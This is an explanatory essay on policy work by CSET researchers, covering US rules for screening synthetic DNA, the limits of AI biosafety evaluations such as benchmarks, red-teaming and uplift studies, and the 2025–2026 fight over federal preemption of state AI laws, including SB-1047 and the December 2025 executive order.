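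Other specialists had mixed reactions to the policy, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have enough money to do the work in time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use. However, Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argued that foreign suppliers may adopt screening anyway to keep selling to American customers.

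Only Congress can close the domestic gap in gene synthesis screening. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, that would require every gene synthesis company selling to US customers to screen orders. In June 2026, GEN's *Open Letter* from researchers, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening. NTI wants Congress to merge the Senate and House bills and pass the result early in 2027.

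### What a safety evaluation can show

In May 2025 CSET published *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer for policymakers by Venkatram, Batalis and their colleague Jessica Ji. Much of it reworks the advice to NIST for a general audience. It divides evaluations into those that test a model's outputs and those that test its effect on people or other systems, and describes two methods of each kind. Its running example is the fear that an AI model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon.

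A capability test checks whether a model can do a specific task, such as correctly describe a given virology experiment. Success is worth knowing about, but the information the model gives may also be easy to find online. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with set answers, so evaluators can use it to compare models. However, a high score does not prove understanding, developers can train for the test, and the questions are sometimes already in a model's training data. Batalis and Venkatram had also told NIST that a benchmark can no longer distinguish between models once they all score near the top.

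In red-teaming, testers try to make a model break its rules. This can reveal weaknesses the developer did not know about, but the results depend heavily on the testers' skill, and they may miss weaknesses that a better team would find. An uplift study comes closest to addressing what policymakers care about. Evaluators set the same task for people with and without access to the model, then compare the results. In biology, they might measure whether the model shortens the time needed to draw up a plan. Nobody carries out the plan, so the study does not show whether the person could do the laboratory work.

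People also vary a great deal in expertise. Venkatram and his coauthors cited a 2024 study by Christopher Mouton and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, in which teams planned a fictional biological attack with or without an LLM. RAND found no significant difference between the two groups' plans. The participants' expertise probably affected the plans more than the model did.

Anthropic got a different result when it tested Claude Opus 4, which it released in the same month as the explainer. In one trial, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic released the model under stricter protections that it had designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations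 of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined that decision. Anthropic called the decision a precaution. It had not shown that Opus 4 was that dangerous, but wrote that "clearly ruling out" the risk was no longer possible.

The models had certainly become more capable in the sixteen months between the two studies, but comparing the results does not establish that they had become dangerous. The tasks, scoring and participants differed, and the CSET explainer had warned about this kind of comparison. Anthropic's trial was also small and, like the other study, went no further than a written plan. The explainer cautioned policymakers against overinterpreting a test, but said much less about what to do when a test can neither confirm a serious danger nor rule it out. Anthropic treated this uncertainty as a reason to add protections, which seems right when the possible harm is a pandemic and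 the downside is some extra security and some refused questions.

### How worried to be

Some specialists are more alarmed than Venkatram and his co-authors. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a researcher at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, described rapid gains in models' biological abilities. According to the summary of the talk, the team has tested AI-written protocols in real laboratories and found that they work. This partly answers the objection that evaluations test only what models write, though a beginner may still fail to carry out a protocol that works for a trained scientist. Christine Wormuth of NTI has said that AI now outperforms many virologists with doctorates on questions about technical laboratory skills. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that screening against lists will probably fail to catch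 AI-designed agents over time, and calls for screening that predicts what a sequence does.

Others think the alarm has drawn attention away from better questions. Epoch AI questioned whether the tests measure the risk of a real weapon at all. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the ways AI could strengthen biosecurity deserve at least as much attention as the ways AI threatens it.

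Batalis and Venkatram are somewhere between these groups. Their second *Bulletin* article, published in December 2025 and summarized in CSET's *Use all the tools of the trade* (2025), covered both the promise of new tools in biotechnology and AI and the need for stronger safeguards that can adapt as the tools change. It struck a similar balance to the 2023 article, with more weight on protection. Evidence since then has given more support to the alarmed side, at least on the knowledge models contain and the quality of their advice. It is much less clear how much that knowledge would help an untrained person in a laboratory.

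Some of their advice is useful whichever side is right. They told NIST that people can cause biological harm without AI, and that deterring attackers, controlling access to materials and preparing for pandemics would help whether or not AI is involved. Gronvall made a similar point about the new DNA policy. She considers screening necessary but only one of many tools, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness, which would also be needed in a natural pandemic.

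## Writing on AI regulation, 2025–2026

Venkatram first published on AI regulation in general in the summer of 2025. His earlier advice to NIST and explainer on safety evaluations, both about how to test AI models, had led up to this work. In June he co-wrote an opinion article on whether states should be free to regulate AI, and he followed it with a report on AI governance and a second opinion article. He also continued to write about biosecurity, and CSET lists an article on that subject between the report and the second opinion article.

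His co-authors changed. Jessica Ji, who had worked on the explainer, is a senior research analyst on CSET's CyberAI Project. Mina Narayanan is a research analyst who works on AI governance and safety. Ngor Luong contributed to the report as a senior research analyst at CSET and had moved to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission by the time it came out.

### The proposed ban on state AI laws

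In May 2025 Congress began debating a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, a provision in the tax and spending package known as the One Big Beautiful Bill. According to *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse* (O'Donoghue, 2025), the provision would have stopped states from making or enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Overriding state law with federal law is called preemption. Congress often preempts state rules by replacing them with a federal rule, but no federal AI rules accompanied this provision.

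Ji, Venkatram and Narayanan opposed the ban in *The Hill* on 19 June. According to the summary in CSET's *States are regulating AI when Congress won’t. Don’t take away their power* (2025), they warned that it would undermine efforts to strengthen American AI innovation and national security. Supporters of the ban also cited innovation.

One argument for state laws is that they build the institutions AI governance needs, such as competent auditors, officials who understand the technology, and channels for companies to report problems. If a state requires audits, firms have a reason to learn how to do them, and Congress can later copy whatever works. A ten-year ban on such laws would have delayed much of this, even if Congress had decided after two years that it wanted a national system. State politicians were keen to keep legislating, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security,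 cited an open letter from 62 legislators in 32 states supporting state AI legislation.

The Center for Data Innovation (2025), a technology think tank, made the opposing case. State legislators had introduced more than 550 AI bills by March 2025, and the center feared that companies would face dozens of conflicting or duplicate requirements without knowing how each state would enforce them. It also pointed out that every legislature needs advice from AI policy experts, who are few. This is a good reply to the argument about institutions, because fifty states would be competing for the same small group of people.

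Most bills never become law, so 550 bills will not produce 550 sets of rules, but differing state laws are still a real problem. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* notes that businesses have long complained about the cost of complying with California's privacy law, and that states have conflicting standards for consent. This patchwork is a good reason for Congress to pass a national law, but a much weaker reason to forbid state laws when there is no national law to replace them.

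Seventeen Republican governors also signed a letter against the ban, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

### *AI Governance at the Frontier*

The November 2025 report is the longest of Venkatram's works on AI policy, and it takes no side on how to govern AI. In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) offered policymakers a way to compare the many plans that companies, campaigners and legislators send them. The work may go back to 2024, because CSET's document number for it begins with that year and the authors drafted it before California lawmakers proposed SB-53, the state's current law on frontier AI. ("Frontier" systems are those at or slightly beyond the present cutting edge.)

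The method is to identify assumptions, which the authors define as conditions that must be true for a proposal to work. For example, a law that requires outside audits will fail, however well it is written, unless there are auditors who know how to examine an AI system and can get access to it.

To find the assumptions, the paper first broke each proposal into four parts: why govern, what to govern, who governs, and how. It left out "when" because the proposals rarely discussed the order of their measures. It then looked at how the parts depend on each other. The "why" shows which risks the drafters thought important and who they thought should be in charge. Comparing "who" with "how" shows whether those given a task could do it. Comparing "how" with "why" and "what" shows whether the measures would achieve the goal. Finally, the paper compared the proposals and counted an assumption as shared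 if at least two of the five made it.

| Proposal | Who wrote it | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (October 2023) | OpenAI | The company's own testing, monitoring and security |
| *Zero Trust AI Governance* (August 2023) | Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) | Enforcing existing consumer, competition and anti-discrimination law; independent audits |
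| *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023) | 24 scholars from think tanks, universities, companies and a law firm | Safety standards, disclosure to regulators, licences for the riskiest models |
| SB-1047 (February 2024) | California state senators led by Scott Wiener | Safety protocols, audits, civil liability, the ability to shut a model down |
| *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (April 2024) | Four US senators | A federal oversight body, licences based on tests, reports on large purchases of computing power |

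#### SB-1047 as an example

SB-1047 passed the California legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill aimed to reduce the risks of frontier AI while promoting innovation and fair access. It covered models trained with more than a set amount of computing power and was meant to prevent "critical harm", including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

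The bill required developers to write a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor, report incidents and be able to shut a model down completely. Companies that rent out computing power had to identify their customers and determine whether any were training a covered model. A state agency would update the definition of a covered model and set the rules for audits, and the attorney general could sue.

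The first assumption is that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe. The second is about who should be in charge. Developers would write their own protocols and be liable for damage, but the authors judged that the state had the larger role because it would issue the guidance and enforce the law.

The bill also depended on people being able to carry it out. The state agency needed staff with enough technical knowledge to keep the definition up to date. The audits needed independent auditors and clear standards, and research cited in the paper found both lacking. The measures also assumed that computing power is a reasonable guide to how dangerous a model is, that developers can prevent the theft of their models, and that someone can trace a harm back to the model that caused it.

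Of the five proposals, only SB-1047 assumed that a "kill switch" is possible, meaning that a developer can shut a model down entirely and a computing company can cut a customer off. This is plausible while the model runs on the developer's own machines. If somebody steals a copy, the developer can no longer switch off every version, so the kill switch works only if the assumption about theft also holds. The paper discusses such links between assumptions in an appendix but leaves the detailed analysis for others. This omission matters because a plan can be likely to fail even when each of its assumptions looks reasonable on its own.

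#### What the comparison found

The proposals overlapped most on institutions. All five relied on risk management standards, disclosures from AI companies, and information sharing among developers, users and government. Four of the five assumed that governments could handle technical work such as setting standards, four that capable outside auditors existed, and four that developers could turn general guidance into practice.

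The proposals had much less in common in their techniques. Only two or three relied on any one of watermarking AI content, tracing harms to a model, preventing theft or monitoring the use of computing power. But every proposal except Zero Trust included identifying and tracking risks before they cause harm. OpenAI's plan was the only one to give industry the main oversight role and the only one to focus on a model's release, while others also included controls during development.

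The counts overstate some of this agreement. OpenAI's plan is counted as supporting disclosure because it proposed telling other AI companies about weaknesses and publishing a document on how each system works. It includes nothing specific about informing the government, so it would be of little help to a regulator who wanted mandatory reports. According to the paper, a proposal's silence on an assumption also does not mean its drafters disagreed with it. Because the counts cover only five American proposals from 2023 and 2024, they are best read as an illustration of the method.

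The authors advised policymakers to use assumptions to find out what people really disagree about. The scholars and the California senators both feared catastrophe, for instance, but only the scholars wanted licences, and only SB-1047 required reports from companies that sell computing power. The authors also advised working on whatever several plans need, such as better ways of sharing information about AI. A government that funds these makes all five proposals easier to carry out, and it can do so before choosing among them. They worried that several plans might depend on the same few auditors, and suggested spreading the work or attracting new people into it.

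The second piece of advice is more useful because it gives a cautious government something to do while the larger arguments continue. But the method cannot show whether an assumption is true, which requires evidence, or whether a goal is worth the trade-offs, which requires a value judgement. It also helps little with the dispute in *The Hill* over whether California or Washington should regulate AI, because the comparison groups both as "government actors".

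### The executive order of December 2025

Within months, a House Republican leader suggested reviving the ban by adding it to the annual defence bill. Opponents, including Republican state leaders, defeated that attempt too. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

The administration's case was mostly about competition with other countries. American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", according to the order as quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets*, and a patchwork of fifty regimes makes compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". Another objection in the order was that state rules could make companies "embed ideological bias" in their models, according to Skadden's *White House Launches National Framework Seeking To Preempt State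 AI Regulation* (2025). Trump had written earlier that week that the country needed "only One Rulebook" to keep its lead in AI, according to National Law Review's *Executive Overreach or Innovation Savior* (2025). The point about start-ups is the strongest, because small companies can't afford lawyers in every state as large ones can.

The order created a Justice Department task force "whose sole responsibility shall be to challenge State AI laws" and took steps to withhold broadband money and other federal funds from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*. It also called for federal legislation. The preemption was not meant to cover lawful state laws on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI, according to Government Technology.

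Venkatram, Narayanan and Ji wrote about the order in *The National Interest* on 29 January 2026, this time with Venkatram as first author. CSET's *The Complicated Politics of Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) describes the article as examining the legal, political and governance challenges the order creates.

Brennan Center's *Trump’s AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) explains that the Constitution gives the president no power to preempt state AI rules by executive order, and that Congress has not delegated that power to him. The federal government can still sue, but a judge would have to find that a particular state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. CSIS objected that the administration was attacking state laws well before the country had a lasting federal framework.

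The administration announced the order's task force in January 2026, but the Commerce Department had not published its list of onerous state laws by late March, more than two weeks after it was due, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

### The White House framework and Congress

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a list of recommendations for a national AI law. CSET's analysis, *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, appears on Venkatram's profile, so he probably contributed to it. But CSET credits it only to "CSET researchers", so none of its remarks can safely be attributed to him.

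The framework asks Congress to bar states from three kinds of regulation:

- rules on the development of AI;
- rules on using AI for anything that would be lawful without it;
- penalties for developers when other people use their models to break the law.

The CSET researchers thought these categories too broad to be clear. They asked whether the second would cover AI that helps decide who gets a job or medical care, and whether it would stop a state from requiring models to refuse harmful requests. They concluded that the administration would probably prefer Congress to ban such state rules without passing federal ones. The first category alone would rule out most of SB-1047.

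They also noted that the framework says little about frontier risks and only calls on agencies to understand and plan for those that affect national security. It puts child protection first, which they thought might be a way to make preemption easier to accept. They expected resistance in both parties, and lawsuits from some states if Congress passed it. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had helped defeat the earlier ban, would override state laws only where they conflicted with its own protections.

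In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a House draft that offered more in exchange for preemption. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the leading AI companies twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft does answer part of the objection to the 2025 ban, because states would give way to actual federal rules, and for a much shorter time.

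Congress had not settled the question by December 2026. EPIC, one of the groups behind the Zero Trust proposal, had contested every federal move towards preemption over the past year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). After the Democrats won the midterm elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to survive but thought a federal standard might follow. Such a standard could set a minimum that states may exceed, or it could limit what they may require, which is closer to what the White House has asked for.
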